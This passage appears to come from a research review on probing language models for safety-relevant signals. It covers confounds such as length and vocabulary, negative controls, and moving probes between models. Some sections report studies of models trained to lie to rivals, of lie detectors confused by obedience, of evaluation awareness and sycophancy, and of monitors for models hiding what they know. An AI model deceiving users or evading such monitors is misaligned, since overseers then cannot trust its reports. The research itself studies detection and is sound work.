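|---|---|---|
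| Pythia: same model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Pythia: same initial weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 |
| Pythia: different initial weights, same data order | 16% | 1.9 |
| Pythia: both different | 19% | 0.8 |
| OLMo: same model | 86% | 9.6 |
| OLMo: same initial weights, different corpus | 37% | 2.1 |
| OLMo: different initial weights, same corpus | 48% | 3.4 |
| OLMo: both different | 37% | 2.5 |
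| Different sizes of Pythia | 18% | 1.9 |
| Pythia and OLMo | 14% | 2.5 |

Every row had many more successes than chance would produce. For example, when Pythia models differed in both initial weights and data order, 5,010 students succeeded, whereas chance would produce more than 586 successes only one time in twenty. So none of these shared properties is necessary for transfer.

But the effect is much weaker between different models. The median gain fell from 35.3 points to 0.8 in Pythia and from 9.6 to 2.5 in OLMo. These medians leave out the unsuccessful students, which were the majority whenever the models differed, so the typical gain was even smaller. Some of the strongest transfer between Pythia models also required training the student for so long that it became worse at predicting ordinary text.

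Of the results here, the OLMo rows come closest to testing the effect of shared data. When the teacher and student shared only the corpus, 48% of students succeeded, compared with 37% when they shared neither the corpus nor the initial weights. A shared corpus may help a little, but Tang and colleagues tested only whether transfer occurred in each row, not whether the rows differed. Transfer was strong only when the teacher and student came from the same model.

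How often each number occurs transmits part of the preference. Tang and colleagues counted how often each number came first in the teacher's answers, then took sequences from an unmodified model and replaced every number with one drawn at random according to those frequencies. This removed any pattern in the order of the numbers, but the new sequences still produced 40% to 92% of the original transfer within Pythia models, though only 5% to 36% in OLMo. Earlier researchers had shuffled the numbers in data from larger chat models and lost most of the effect, so frequencies may matter less in the models people use.

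Anyone can count these frequencies in the data, but nobody could infer the teacher's preference for dogs from the counts. The student presumably acquires this preference because its own weights already connect those numbers with dogs. A model with different connections might learn something else from them, or nothing.

Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) offer an account of this connection in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*. They found that an instruction such as "You love cats" shifts the teacher's internal state mainly along one direction, and that training on the teacher's numbers shifts the student along a similar one. When they undid the student's shift along that direction, more than half of the preference it had acquired disappeared.

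Blank and colleagues then tested whether such directions carry over between Qwen2.5-7B and OLMo-3-7B. For ten traits, they extracted a direction from each model, added it to that model's internal state, and checked whether the model got better at predicting text the other had produced under the same trait. The directions helped most reliably with text from the model they came from. OLMo's directions made it worse at predicting Qwen's numbers and made no difference to how well it predicted Qwen text that could express the trait openly. This is only indirect evidence that transfer between the two families would fail, because the test did not involve training a student from one family on text from the other.

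The two studies conflict less than they seem to. A small gain in 14% of students could easily disappear in an average over ten traits. The Pythia and OLMo models also had similar tokenizers, which split text into tokens, so Tang and colleagues did not rule out that a teacher and student need similar tokenizers.

Transfer between models was more reliable when the student learned from the teacher's probabilities for every possible next token. A preference for bears passed between different models in 26 of 30 pairs, some of which combined Qwen2.5 with Qwen3. But those probabilities can reveal the preference directly, because the teacher more often assigns a high probability to "bear" as the next word. In a variant of this experiment, the researchers left animal names out of the training loss, and almost nothing passed from a small Pythia model to a larger one.

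Hidden traces in unrelated text are therefore probably a minor reason why model families such as Qwen and Llama share traits. However, all these experiments concern preferences for things like animals and colours, mostly in small models. Ordinary distillation data has far more relevant content than a list of numbers, and Tang and colleagues cite two studies in which preferences passed between families through prose, even after filtering. If distillation spreads a safety signal, it most likely does so through the content of the teacher's answers.

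### Why corpus and family are hard to separate

To find out whether a safety signal comes from the training corpus, researchers would ideally have several model families, each trained on each of several corpora. They could then change the corpus while keeping the family fixed, or the reverse. Public models cover very few of these combinations. Switching from Llama to Qwen changes the corpus, but also the tokenizer, the fine-tuning and many design details. Neither Meta nor Alibaba publishes its full training data, so outsiders cannot tell how much the corpora differ.

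The OLMo models, one family trained on several corpora, fill one row of the grid. The Pile, a public text collection that several developers have used to train their own model families, provides a column. Vera Zúñiga (2026), in *What a Cross-Model Fixed-Point Census Can and Cannot Arbitrate About Repetition*, used it to study why language models get stuck in loops. Some researchers blame repetition in the training data, and others blame mechanisms inside the trained network.

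Vera Zúñiga gave each of 17 models two random tokens, took the model's most likely next token, and repeated the step with the latest two tokens. The experiment measured the share of 96 such starts that ended with the model repeating a single token forever. Among models with roughly 150 million parameters trained on the Pile, this share was 43% for Pythia, 5% for GPT-Neo, and zero for RWKV and Mamba, which have other architectures. The large gap between Pythia and GPT-Neo persisted across a wide range of sizes. Training on the same corpus therefore does not guarantee the same behaviour. The transformer architecture does not explain the gap either, since Pythia and GPT-Neo are both transformers and come from the same laboratory.

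In six of the seven Pythia and GPT-Neo models, the most frequent end point was the newline token. The Pythia models stayed there, while the GPT-Neo models mostly left and returned. Vera Zúñiga suggests that the corpus determines where a model tends to go and that something in the weights determines whether it stays. For a safety signal, the corpus might similarly determine which topics a model associates with harm, while other training choices determine whether a single direction separates those topics from the rest.

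The census also shows that a single column can establish little. Eight of the 17 models often got stuck, and they came from seven families and five corpora. But among the families trained on the Pile, only Pythia often got stuck, so Vera Zúñiga could not show that the difference between families would be the same on another corpus. Changing the corpus within one family was not a clean test either. A Pythia model trained on a version of the Pile without near-duplicates got stuck in 43% of starts, compared with 46% for the original model. But the shorter corpus ran out before training ended, so the model was trained on much of it twice, which restored some of the repetition.

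Comparing more models does not solve the problem if the models' characteristics are correlated. *Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets* (Ciernik, Linhardt and colleagues, 2025) found that 64 vision models grouped most clearly by training objective, such as matching images to captions, whereas Sirikova and Chan's smaller comparison had found groups by architecture. Ciernik and colleagues acknowledge that objective, training data, architecture and size are often correlated among public models, so groups that seem to reflect one of them may partly reflect another.

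A safety team could still learn something by running its probe on the Pile families and the OLMo versions. If the signal were much stronger in some OLMo versions than in others, the corpus would be the likely reason. An equally strong signal in all of them would be harder to interpret, because these corpora come largely from the web and all contain people's opinions about what is harmful. Astronomers could compare a model trained only on spectra with models trained only on images, but every corpus large enough to train a capable language model is full of human judgements. A more practical experiment would be to remove one harmful topic from a corpus, train two otherwise identical models with and without it, and fit a probe for that topic on each.

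## The view that the signal lies in the test set

Removing a topic from a training corpus would reveal little if the probe responded to something other than that topic. Suppose every harmful text in the test set is a one-line question and every harmless one is a long paragraph. A probe could separate them by length, and it would work equally well whether or not the model was trained on the topic. The researchers might correctly conclude that the signal does not come from the training data, but the probe would be detecting length rather than harm.

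### A score that any encoder can reach

Suppose a nuisance feature such as length, used alone as a score, separates the classes in a test set with an AUROC of *a*. Suppose also that every encoder has a direction that orders the texts as this feature does. AUROC depends only on order, so a probe along this direction will score *a* on every encoder. We should therefore expect ten encoders to all reach *a* or slightly more, even if none of them represents anything about safety.

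Real encoders preserve a feature like length imperfectly, which lowers the AUROC, but often not by much. If a probe's score correlates at r with the feature within each class, and its errors are unrelated to the label, the distance d in the earlier formula AUROC = Φ(d/√2) shrinks to rd. If the feature alone has an AUROC of 0.95, the probe's AUROC is 0.93 when r is 0.9, and 0.88 when r is 0.7. Larger encoders may preserve more detail, so AUROC can rise with model size even if the probes detect only the nuisance feature.

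Length is the limiting case because its score is the same for every encoder, but vocabulary often predicts the label much better. In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) trained probes on Gemma, Llama and Qwen models to separate harmful from harmless prompts. Accuracy on new prompts from the same datasets always exceeded 98%. A naive Bayes classifier, which only counts words and short phrases, reached 84% to 100%, usually more than 95%. Lee and Kondor similarly found that a classifier based on word counts had an AUROC of 0.90 to 0.98 on toxic text and on jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get past a model's safeguards. On sentiment, word counts reached only 0.83, against 0.97 for a probe, because they miss the meaning of phrases like "not bad".

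These results do not prove that the probes rely on vocabulary. Words like "bomb" are more common in harmful requests, so a detector of harm and a detector of such words will both score well on an easy test set. Only texts that the two would classify differently can distinguish them. Wang and colleagues' probes did badly on such texts, flagging most prompts whose harmful content had been replaced with something innocent.

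*Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) proposes a stricter reporting rule, under which a probe is evidence of information inside the model only to the extent that it beats the strongest text-only baseline. The rule is sensible, but its result depends on which baselines a team tries. An encoder computes its vector from the text, so the vector cannot contain anything the text does not determine. As *Excess Separability* (2026) notes, a sufficiently flexible probe can recover any property computable from the input. A sufficiently flexible text classifier could too. Beating word counts therefore shows that a probe uses something beyond word counts, but that could still be tone or format.

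### Four encoders and three collections

Kadadekar's audit of response safety combines several of these checks. It uses two sentence encoders, MiniLM and mpnet, two sizes of Qwen2.5, and three collections of responses. People labelled the responses in BeaverTails and PKU-SafeRLHF, and a jury of language models labelled those in Aegis 2.0.

Kadadekar kept all the responses to a prompt together, in either the training data or the test data, so that a probe could not benefit from having seen a test prompt in training. A probe could still exploit the prompts, because some kinds of prompt attract more unsafe responses than others. On the full collections, a score computed from the prompt alone reached an AUROC of 0.679 to 0.731 on BeaverTails and 0.741 to 0.831 on PKU-SafeRLHF. A team that overlooked this could have reported a strong response-safety signal on all four encoders without measuring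 anything about the responses.

The main comparison therefore used only BeaverTails prompts that had both safe and unsafe responses, and only PKU-SafeRLHF pairs with one response of each kind. The prompt-only score then fell to between 0.522 and 0.548 on BeaverTails and to exactly 0.5 on PKU-SafeRLHF. Such matching was not possible on Aegis, where the prompt-only score was still 0.621 to 0.649.

In the table, safe responses should score higher, and the ranges cover the four encoders. The style baseline is a logistic regression on 12 surface features, including length, punctuation, capital letters and stock refusal phrases.

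| Collection | Length | Style | Similarity to the average safe response | Safe-minus-unsafe direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BeaverTails | 0.529 | 0.561 | 0.509–0.545 | 0.588–0.622 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 0.595 | 0.640 | 0.457–0.501 | 0.668–0.738 |
| Aegis 2.0 | 0.554 | 0.615 | 0.358–0.405 | 0.754–0.793 |

Similarity to the average safe response performed worse than the style baseline in every case. On Aegis, unsafe responses tended to be more similar to the average safe response than safe ones were.

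Kadadekar proves that safe examples alone cannot prevent this. Scale every representation to length one, and suppose that the average safe vector has length s and points in direction e. If we score each response by its inner product with e, safe responses score s on average. Now suppose that every unsafe response lies either at e or at −e, in proportions (1 + b)/2 and (1 − b)/2. Unsafe responses then score b on average, and the gap between the classes is

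average safe score − average unsafe score = s − b

If s is 0.6 and b is 0.2, the gap is 0.4 and safe responses score higher. If b is 0.9 instead, the gap is −0.3 and unsafe responses score higher. The safe responses are identical in both cases, so we could not tell which case we are in from safe responses alone, however many we had.

The safe-minus-unsafe direction avoids the problem because it uses both averages. If the averages are μₛ and μᵤ, the gap along μₛ − μᵤ is ‖μₛ − μᵤ‖², which cannot be negative. In the real data the two averages pointed in nearly the same direction, with cosines of 0.825 to 0.999, so the sign of the similarity score depended on how far each average extended in that direction.

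The similarity score was inverted on Aegis with all four encoders, although they differ in size, design and training, so the failure replicated as consistently as the success. If agreement among encoders were proof, this result would prove that unsafe responses are closer than safe ones to the typical safe response. For both scores, the ranges for the three collections do not overlap, so the choice of collection mattered more than the choice of encoder.

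The safe-minus-unsafe direction beat the length and style baselines everywhere, so those features do not fully explain its performance. Its lead over style was only 0.03 to 0.06 on BeaverTails, and its largest lead was on Aegis, where the prompts could have contributed. Logistic regression on the representations is a fairer comparison, since the style baseline is also a logistic regression, and it did better, with 0.632 to 0.695 on BeaverTails and 0.733 to 0.843 on PKU-SafeRLHF. The responses therefore probably contain some signal beyond simple style. The direction is still far from a usable filter, because at a threshold that lets through 5% of unsafe responses, it accepted at most 9.5% of the safe ones on BeaverTails.

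### Truth and obedience

A nuisance feature can also match the label perfectly in the data used to fit a probe. In *The Truth Was Never Gone*, Jayabahu (2026) studied a game in which the system prompt gives a language model a secret bit, 0 or 1. A user who claims to be an ally or a rival then asks for the bit. The model should give an ally the true bit and a rival the other one.

| Speaker | Secret bit | Prescribed answer |
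|---|---|---|
| Ally | 0 | 0 |
| Ally | 1 | 1 |
| Rival | 0 | 1 |
| Rival | 1 | 0 |

Suppose a researcher fits a truth probe on the ally trials, where the model is honest. The secret bit and the prescribed answer are the same on all of these trials, so a probe for one is also a probe for the other. Jayabahu calls this *perfect aliasing*. On rival trials the two labels are opposites, so the probe's AUROC for the truth and its AUROC for the prescribed answer add up to one. If the probe tracks the prescribed answer, it will look like an inverted truth detector on those trials.

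Jayabahu used rewards to train Gemma-2-9B until it lied to every rival. On rival trials, truth probes fitted on ally trials had an average AUROC of 0.006 at the final layer, while probes fitted on both kinds of trial scored 1.000 on the same internal states. The pattern was similar in Llama-3.1-8B (0.056 and 1.000) and Qwen2.5-14B (0.023 and 1.000). A researcher who fitted probes only on ally trials could therefore have wrongly concluded, in three model families, that the model had learned to hide the truth or had stopped representing it.

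The second kind of probe had advantages besides the separation of the two labels. It was trained on about twice as many examples, including labelled lies, which a company may not have for a model it has not yet caught lying. The prompt also stated the bit, so the probe may have read a retained copy of it. In a harder version, where Gemma had to work out the bit by comparing two numbers, the probe stayed at chance through layer 16 and reached 1.000 only in later layers, which suggests it was not just reading a copy.

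Another of Jayabahu's experiments used a single model, Llama-3.1-8B, with different instructions about deceiving rivals. New probes trained on ally trials for each instruction had AUROCs from 0.080 to 1.000 on rival trials, while one fixed probe scored between 0.875 and 1.000 across the same instructions. For one instruction, both probes were perfect on ally trials, but on rival trials the new probe scored 0.080 and the fixed probe 0.986. So when a replication with new probes gives different results on two encoders, the difference may come from the fitting, even if both encoders represent the property equally well.

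Jayabahu does not claim that aliasing explains other researchers' failed probes. But von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, found a related confusion between truth and obedience in published lie detectors. In one test, they asked for 7 + 6 in square brackets and compared the answers "(13)", which is correct but breaks the instruction, and "[11]", which is wrong but follows it. On Llama 3.3 70B, all but one of the earlier probes had an AUROC below 0.4 for correctness, and the exception scored 0.000 on a different test. Results on two Gemma models were similar.

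Von Klinski and colleagues then trained a probe on data that included cases where the instructions demanded a false answer. It scored 1.000 on the bracket test, which is unsurprising because they designed the training data to separate truth from obedience. Its score of 0.976 when the model was told to play characters such as a conspiracy theorist is more impressive, because the earlier probes scored between 0.325 and 0.901 there. They expect other confounds to remain. On one Gemma model, an earlier probe was nearly perfect on all three of their confound tests but scored 0.171 on the characters.

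### A direction that orders pairs but not programs

Researchers often try to remove nuisance features by comparing matched pairs. Melo, Catarino and colleagues (2026) did this in *When Models Know but Can't Linearly Say* by giving eight models C programs, each in a vulnerable and a repaired version. The two versions usually share an author, a purpose and most of their text, so those features cannot separate them.

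They used the difference of means as a vulnerability direction. In their main analysis, it correctly ordered 87% to 88% of new pairs at most layers. It also hardly changed from layer to layer, with an average cosine of 0.993 until near the end of the network. The result held in all eight models and in three datasets. But when probes classified single programs without the other version for comparison, AUROC peaked at 0.648.

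These results are compatible because programs differ from one another far more than a program differs from its repaired version. Suppose scores are normally distributed with a standard deviation of one unit among programs, and vulnerability raises a program's score by 0.54 units on average. The AUROC on single programs is then Φ(0.54/√2), or about 0.65. If the increase varies between pairs with a standard deviation of 0.47, it is positive in Φ(0.54/0.47), or about 87%, of pairs. A monitor that checks proposed edits could use such a direction because it can compare each program with the version before the edit, but a monitor that judges unfamiliar programs one at a time could not rely on it.

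The direction also may not represent vulnerability. The vulnerable programs in one dataset were 20% longer on average, so Melo and colleagues removed the part of each representation that length could predict. They report that the direction remained. However, their breakdown by model, in which peak AUROC stayed between 0.64 and 0.66, covers single programs and not the pairs, where a length difference would matter most.

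Melo and colleagues also acknowledge that the direction may track code changes in general. Every pair consists of code before and after an edit, and programmers may edit code in similar ways whether or not they are fixing a security flaw. Matching removed the differences between programs, but the edit could still confound the result, and all eight models were given the same edits. Pairs from ordinary code tidying would test this, but they found only one such dataset, which has 16 examples and is for the related language C++.

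### Probes that pass

The nuisance argument is easiest to answer when someone names the nuisance. Researchers can then balance it across the classes, train a baseline that uses nothing else, or write texts in which it points to the wrong answer. For example, studies of whether models can tell a test from real use have often compared benchmark questions with chat messages, which also differ in format. *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* (2026) varies format and context (test or real use) separately, partly by rewriting users' queries as rigid benchmark questions. According to *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026), Devbunova found that standard probes mainly tracked format, but that training on paired data that separated format from context recovered a real signal of context.

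Choo, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Structured but Silent*, tested probes on user requests with deliberately misleading wording. The probes predicted whether a request needs outside information, whether it needs calculation or other processing, and whether it would change something in the world, such as by making a booking. The last prediction matters for the safety of AI agents. One request mentions a report titled "Current Stock" that lists 44 USB-C cables, and asks how many cables the report lists. The title suggests a need to look up live inventory, but the request already contains the answer.

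They fitted the probes on 1,600 ordinary requests. They counted a prediction as correct only if all three parts were right, which would happen 12.5% of the time by random guessing.

| Method | Ordinary requests | Misleading requests |
|---|---|---|
| Probes on Llama, Qwen, Gemma and Mistral | 92.5–94.8% | 58.2–62.3% |
| Word counts | 83.3% | 38.6% |
| Words and short strings of letters | 86.0% | 35.9% |
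| E5 sentence encoder | 84.1% | 37.3% |

On misleading requests, the probes outperformed the baselines by about 20 percentage points or more in all four families, so they must have used something that the baselines missed. The baselines came fairly close to the probes on ordinary requests, and those results alone might suggest that the probes also relied mainly on wording. The probes scored 30 to 34 points lower on misleading requests than on ordinary ones, which suggests that surface cues had contributed to their success. Language models wrote and screened the misleading requests, and Choo and colleagues accept that other stylistic shortcuts may remain.

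Probes for safety tasks have passed similar checks. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025) found that its probe clearly outperformed a classifier based on word statistics. *Regime-Conditional Verification* (2026) used probes to find unsafe items that a safety classifier had missed. The probes caught 29% to 81% of them, depending on the classifier and dataset. A baseline using words and short strings of letters caught 7% to 56%, and was at least 21.6 points worse than the probes in all six combinations. *Telling FIBS* (2026) goes further by including lies that nobody could identify from the transcript alone, so a text baseline could not detect them either.

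### Encoders that should fail

Teams usually add encoders they expect to succeed. They could learn more from one that ought to lack the property but would still register the nuisance. Epidemiologists call this a *negative control*. If people who had a flu vaccine also broke fewer bones, the vaccine probably wouldn't be the reason, and researchers would suspect that healthier people were more likely to get vaccinated. *Negative controls and how to use them* gives two main requirements. The control must have no causal connection to what the researchers are studying, and the suspected bias must affect both in the same way.

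In the earlier harmfulness example, with its 30% chance of a confound, four positive encoders gave a likelihood ratio of only 3.3. Suppose the team adds a control that cannot represent harm but detects the confound 95% of the time, with a 5% false positive rate when the confound is absent. Suppose the confound is also equally likely whether or not the signal is real. If the signal is real, the probability of a negative control is 0.7 × 0.95 + 0.3 × 0.05, or 0.68. If the signal is not real, the probability of four positive encoders and a negative control is about 0.3 × 0.05, or 0.015. A negative control therefore raises the likelihood ratio to about 45. A positive control lowers it to 1.1, which leaves the team with almost no evidence that its signal is real.

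An untrained network is one possible control. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) is named after an experiment in which neuroscientists scanned a dead salmon while showing it photographs of people, and standard analysis found brain regions that seemed to respond to the people's emotions. The paper runs a similar test on BERT, a small language model, by comparing it with 100 copies that have random weights. Probes for the sentiment of film reviews beat guessing at every layer of the trained model, but they did not do significantly better at any layer than probes on the random copies.

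Other properties did depend on training. In a small Pythia model, probes that predicted the location of a named place did significantly better at the final layers than in copies with random layers. However, much of the information was already in the vectors for individual tokens, which the copies kept from the trained model. *The Signs Were Always There* (2026) used the same procedure to find meaningful features in trained and untrained models from three families. The untrained models scored 0.60 to 0.68 and the trained ones 0.76 to 0.84.

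Weak encoders can also serve as controls. The E5 sentence encoder did no better than word counts on Choo and colleagues' misleading requests, so not every encoder picks up whatever the four language models share there. *Caught in the Act* (Boxo, Yoo and colleagues, 2025) fitted deception probes on models of different sizes. The probes performed at chance on models with 1.5 billion parameters and reached 70% to 80% on models above 7 billion. This is evidence against a crude cue such as length, which a small model should pick up, but weaker evidence against a subtle difference in style, which the small models might also have missed.

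The same caution applies to any control that fails. For example, a word-count classifier that adjusts for text length may be unable to detect length, so its failure would not rule length out. *Negative controls*, a review of the method's pitfalls, adds that two opposite biases can cancel and make a control look clean. If the harmful texts in a test set are shorter but contain more alarming words, a simple control might pick up both differences and still score near 0.5. Controls that each measure one cue, such as Kadadekar's length baseline, are less prone to this problem.

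## Whether a probe trained on one model works on another

To find out whether a probe works on another model, researchers have to apply it to that model without refitting it. Baselines and controls can show that the probe detects more than length or vocabulary, but they can't show whether it transfers.

### Two ways to move a probe

Both methods use anchors to match the two models. As an invented example, suppose that each model represents texts in two dimensions and that the second model's representations are a rotated copy of the first's.

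| Text | First model | Second model | Cosine with anchors 1 and 2, in either model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anchor 1 | (5, 0) | (−3, 4) | 1, 0 |
| Anchor 2 | (0, 5) | (−4, −3) | 0, 1 |
| Unsafe text | (3, 4) | (−5, 0) | 0.6, 0.8 |
| Safe text | (−4, 3) | (0, −5) | −0.8, 0.6 |

On the first model, the difference of means is (3, 4) − (−4, 3) = (7, 1). Using this as the probe's weights gives the unsafe text a score of 25 and the safe text a score of −25. On the second model, the same weights give the unsafe text −35 and the safe text −5, so the probe ranks them in the wrong order.

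*Relative representations* solve this by replacing a model's own coordinates with similarities to the anchors. *Relative representations enable zero-shot latent space communication* (Moschella, Maiorca and colleagues, 2022) measures similarity by the cosine of the angle between two vectors. The unsafe text has a cosine of 0.6 with anchor 1 and 0.8 with anchor 2 in both models, because the rotation turns the text and the anchors together. In the new coordinates, the difference of means is (1.4, 0.2), which gives the unsafe text a score of 1 and the safe text a score of −1 on either model.

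The method also works on real vectors. Moschella and colleagues compared two published sets of word vectors, FastText and Word2Vec, which were trained on different text. The two original vectors for the same word had an average cosine of about 0.01. When the researchers described each word by its cosine similarity to 300 anchor words, the average rose to 0.86. Cosines stay the same when a space rotates, flips or grows evenly in all directions, but they change when the origin moves or when one axis stretches more than another, as the verb axis did in encoder C.

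The other method, an *orthogonal Procrustes map*, keeps the models' own coordinates and rotates the probe. It uses the rotation, possibly with a reflection, that brings the first model's anchors as close as possible to the second model's. In two dimensions we can find the angle θ by hand. If x is an anchor's vector in the first model and y is its vector in the second, then after we rotate x by θ its squared distance from y is

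‖x‖² + ‖y‖² − 2[cos θ (x · y) + sin θ (x₁y₂ − x₂y₁)]

Only the square bracket depends on θ, so the best rotation maximizes the sum of these brackets over all anchors. For each anchor in the table, x · y is −15 and x₁y₂ − x₂y₁ is 20, so the sum is −30 cos θ + 40 sin θ. This is largest when cos θ = −0.6 and sin θ = 0.8, a turn of about 127 degrees. Rotating (7, 1) by this angle gives (−5, 5), which scores the unsafe text 25 and the safe text −25 on the second model, as the original probe did on the first.

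For real models, researchers subtract each model's average anchor vector from its anchor vectors, then stack the results into matrices A and B, with one row per anchor. The singular value decomposition AᵀB = UΣVᵀ gives the map UVᵀ. The two models' vectors can have different numbers of dimensions. However, 600 centred anchors span at most 599 dimensions, so the map discards any part of the probe outside that span.

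### Thirty pairs of models

Alpman and Altun used Procrustes maps to move probes among six models with 4 to 12 billion parameters: two from Qwen, two from Gemma, Llama 3.1 8B and OLMo 3 7B. They moved probes from each model to the other five, for a total of 30 ordered pairs. Their 600 neutral anchor sentences came from SQuAD, a reading-comprehension dataset based on Wikipedia. They read each model's vector for the last token of the prompt, 60% of the way through the network.

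The table shows their results for difference-of-means probes. The last column is the share of the AUROC above 0.5 that the probe kept when applied to the other model. All figures are medians, so the last column cannot be calculated exactly from the other two.

| Task | Probe fitted on the target model | Moved probe | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful or harmless request (hh-rlhf) | 0.980 | 0.978 | 99.5% |
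| Unsafe request or safe one with alarming words (XSTest) | 0.976 | 0.970 | 98.8% |
| Hard or easy mathematics problem (MATH-500) | 0.787 | 0.776 | 94.6% |
| True or false answer (TruthfulQA) | 0.873 | 0.824 | 85.6% |

These figures come from the 12 pairs of Qwen and Gemma models. The 18 pairs with Llama or OLMo gave similar shares: 99.0%, 96.5%, 94.4% and 86.6%.

Logistic regression probes usually lost more performance than difference-of-means probes when moved to another model. On XSTest they scored 0.911 after the move, compared with 0.970 for difference of means. Logistic regression can exploit directions in which the training texts vary only slightly, and Alpman and Altun found that models correspond much less well in those directions than in ones with large variation. They also saw that relying on such directions hurt transfer for a linear discriminant, another kind of probe that exploits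 them. On TruthfulQA, more training examples made it better on its own model and worse on the others.

The AUROCs understate how much the gap matters in use. When the researchers set thresholds that flagged about 5% of the safe XSTest prompts, the moved difference of means caught 81% of the unsafe prompts and the moved logistic probe caught 51%. A probe fitted on the target model caught 86%.

On MATH-500, the moved probe worked well even though its direction was more than 80 degrees from that of the newly fitted probe (a cosine of about 0.13). If each class formed a round cloud of points, a probe turned that far would keep only 13% of the separation between classes. The moved probe kept about 95% of its above-chance AUROC, so the clouds must be far from round, with much less variation along the moved probe's direction than along the new probe's.

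However, moving a probe may not save much work. Alpman and Altun estimated that training a new probe as good as the moved one would take at most 4 labelled examples on the target model for XSTest, 19 for hh-rlhf, 21 for TruthfulQA and 57 for MATH-500.

Alpman and Altun also tested Bakker and Louizos's version of relative representations, which joins the vectors from every layer and measures their angles to the anchors. With logistic probes, its median AUROC over the four tasks was 0.712, against 0.820 for logistic probes transferred by Procrustes. This was a hard test for the method because Alpman and Altun used neutral sentences as anchors, whereas Bakker and Louizos had taken theirs from the same dataset as the labelled examples. With anchors chosen that way, the method kept 85% to 99% of the above-chance AUROC, depending on the task.

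### Why a closer fit can transfer worse

A rotation cannot stretch or shrink anything, so a more flexible map should match the anchors better. Alpman and Altun tried several, including neural networks and *ridge regression*, which fits a linear map while penalising large weights. All of them matched the anchors better than the rotation did, but the moved probes performed worse. With 600 anchors, ridge regression raised the average cosine between mapped and actual anchors from 0.60 to 0.71, while the average AUROC of the moved probes fell from 0.88 to 0.85. The probes still performed worse when the maps were fitted with 20,000 anchors, so a shortage of anchors was not the cause.

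A map can fit neutral sentences well while distorting the directions that matter for safety. Suppose that neutral sentences vary much more by topic than by harmfulness, with a sum of squares of 100 along the topic axis and 1 along the harm axis. Ridge regression with a penalty of 10 multiplies each axis by v/(v + 10), where v is its sum of squares, so the topic axis keeps 91% of its length and the harm axis keeps 9%. A probe that gave the two axes equal weight now gives topic ten times the weight of harm, and its direction has turned by 39 degrees. Shrinking the harm axis hardly affects the fit, because the neutral sentences barely vary in harmfulness. A rotation would have preserved the relative lengths of the two axes.

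The real maps behaved similarly. About 97% of the variation in the anchor sentences lay in the top quarter of directions, but 40% of the MATH-500 probe and 20% of the TruthfulQA probe lay outside that quarter. Ridge regression shrank the bottom quarter about seven times as much as the top quarter. With 20,000 anchors, probes moved by Procrustes had an average cosine similarity of 0.43 with newly fitted probes, compared with 0.07 to 0.14 for the flexible maps.

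*Cross-Lingual Alignment Without Joint Training* (2026) reports a similar trade-off between language models trained separately on different languages. In all 36 language pairs, a flexible linear map reproduced the target vectors with less error, but a Procrustes map was better at finding the matching sentence. A good fit on neutral text therefore doesn't replace testing the moved probe on the safety task itself.

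### Reading the text or reading the model

In all four of these tasks, the text alone determines the label, so we can call it an *input label*. For example, a request for a bomb recipe is harmful whichever model receives it. A *behaviour label* records what a particular model does, so the same prompt can have different labels for different models.

Alpman and Altun tested one behaviour label, *sycophancy*, defined here as a model changing its answer to match the user's opinion. Logistic probes fitted on the target model predicted it with an AUROC of 0.82, but probes moved from another model reached only 0.62. With difference-of-means probes, the AUROC fell from 0.78 to 0.71. This test was smaller than the others, with four models, 12 pairs and 32 claims.

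A probe moved to another model might do worse here for two reasons. The source and target models may give in on different prompts, so even a perfect copy of the source probe would predict the wrong behaviour. Or the probe's direction may no longer line up with the signal after the move. To separate these causes, the researchers also tested how well the source probe, still run on the source model, predicts the target model's behaviour.

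| Model whose vectors the probe reads | Model whose behaviour it predicts | Logistic | Difference of means |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source | Source | 0.82 | 0.78 |
| Source | Target | 0.70 | 0.76 |
| Target | Target | 0.62 | 0.71 |

The drop from the first row to the second is due to *label disagreement*, because only the labels change. The drop from the second to the third is *direction loss*, because only the vectors change. Each model is a source as often as it is a target, so the first row is also the average for probes fitted on the target. Label disagreement explains 64% of the loss for logistic probes and 31% for difference-of-means probes, although the second figure is very uncertain.

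The split was clearer on prompts where the user's opinion contradicted the answers both models would otherwise have given. The two models reacted the same way to only 70% of these prompts. The difference of means scored 0.91 in the first row of this comparison and 0.80 in the other two, so label disagreement accounted for 98% of its loss. For logistic probes, the two causes contributed about equally.

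The last two rows also both show 0.80, so the moved probe predicted the target model's behaviour no better from the target's own vectors than the source model's vectors did. The probe may have detected how persuasive a prompt was, which any model can represent, and missed whatever made this particular model give in.

A probe that transfers between models may therefore be detecting properties of the text rather than the model's internal state. *Grounding Probes* (2026) deliberately uses probes this way to predict whether a response is supported by the documents it was meant to draw on. The probes take their input from the vectors of an *observer* model, which processes the finished response but did not write it. Because this method doesn't need the internal state of the model that wrote the response, one probe can check responses from any model, even one that outsiders can only use through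 a company's interface.

This is not a drawback for a filter on harmful requests, since harmfulness is meant to be a property of the request. But it is a serious drawback for a monitor meant to detect when a model is hiding something, because the text may not show what the model knows.

*Masked by Consensus* (2026) tests whether a model's vectors contain private information, such as whether that model recalled the answer, beyond the public information any model can get from the question, such as its topic. Researchers train one probe on the model's own vectors and another on a different model's vectors, both to predict whether the first model will answer correctly. The result would be evidence of private information only if the first probe predicts better.

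Some probes trained on behaviour labels do transfer. Bakker and Louizos trained probes to predict which option a model would choose on multiple-choice questions, and moved them among six models. The moved probes reached AUROCs of 0.98 or higher on every set of questions. The models differed in accuracy, so they cannot all have chosen the same answers, and a probe that used only information about the question could not have predicted each model's choices so well. The probes must have used some information about the target model's own choice. But this information was probably easy to extract, since the vectors came from the last position before the model answered.

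Their test of unsafe responses is weaker evidence. A separate model, Llama Guard, labelled each monitored model's own responses as safe or unsafe, and the moved probes kept 85% of their above-chance AUROC. These labels describe the model's behaviour, but the probes read the vectors of the response itself, so any model that read the same response might have detected the problem.

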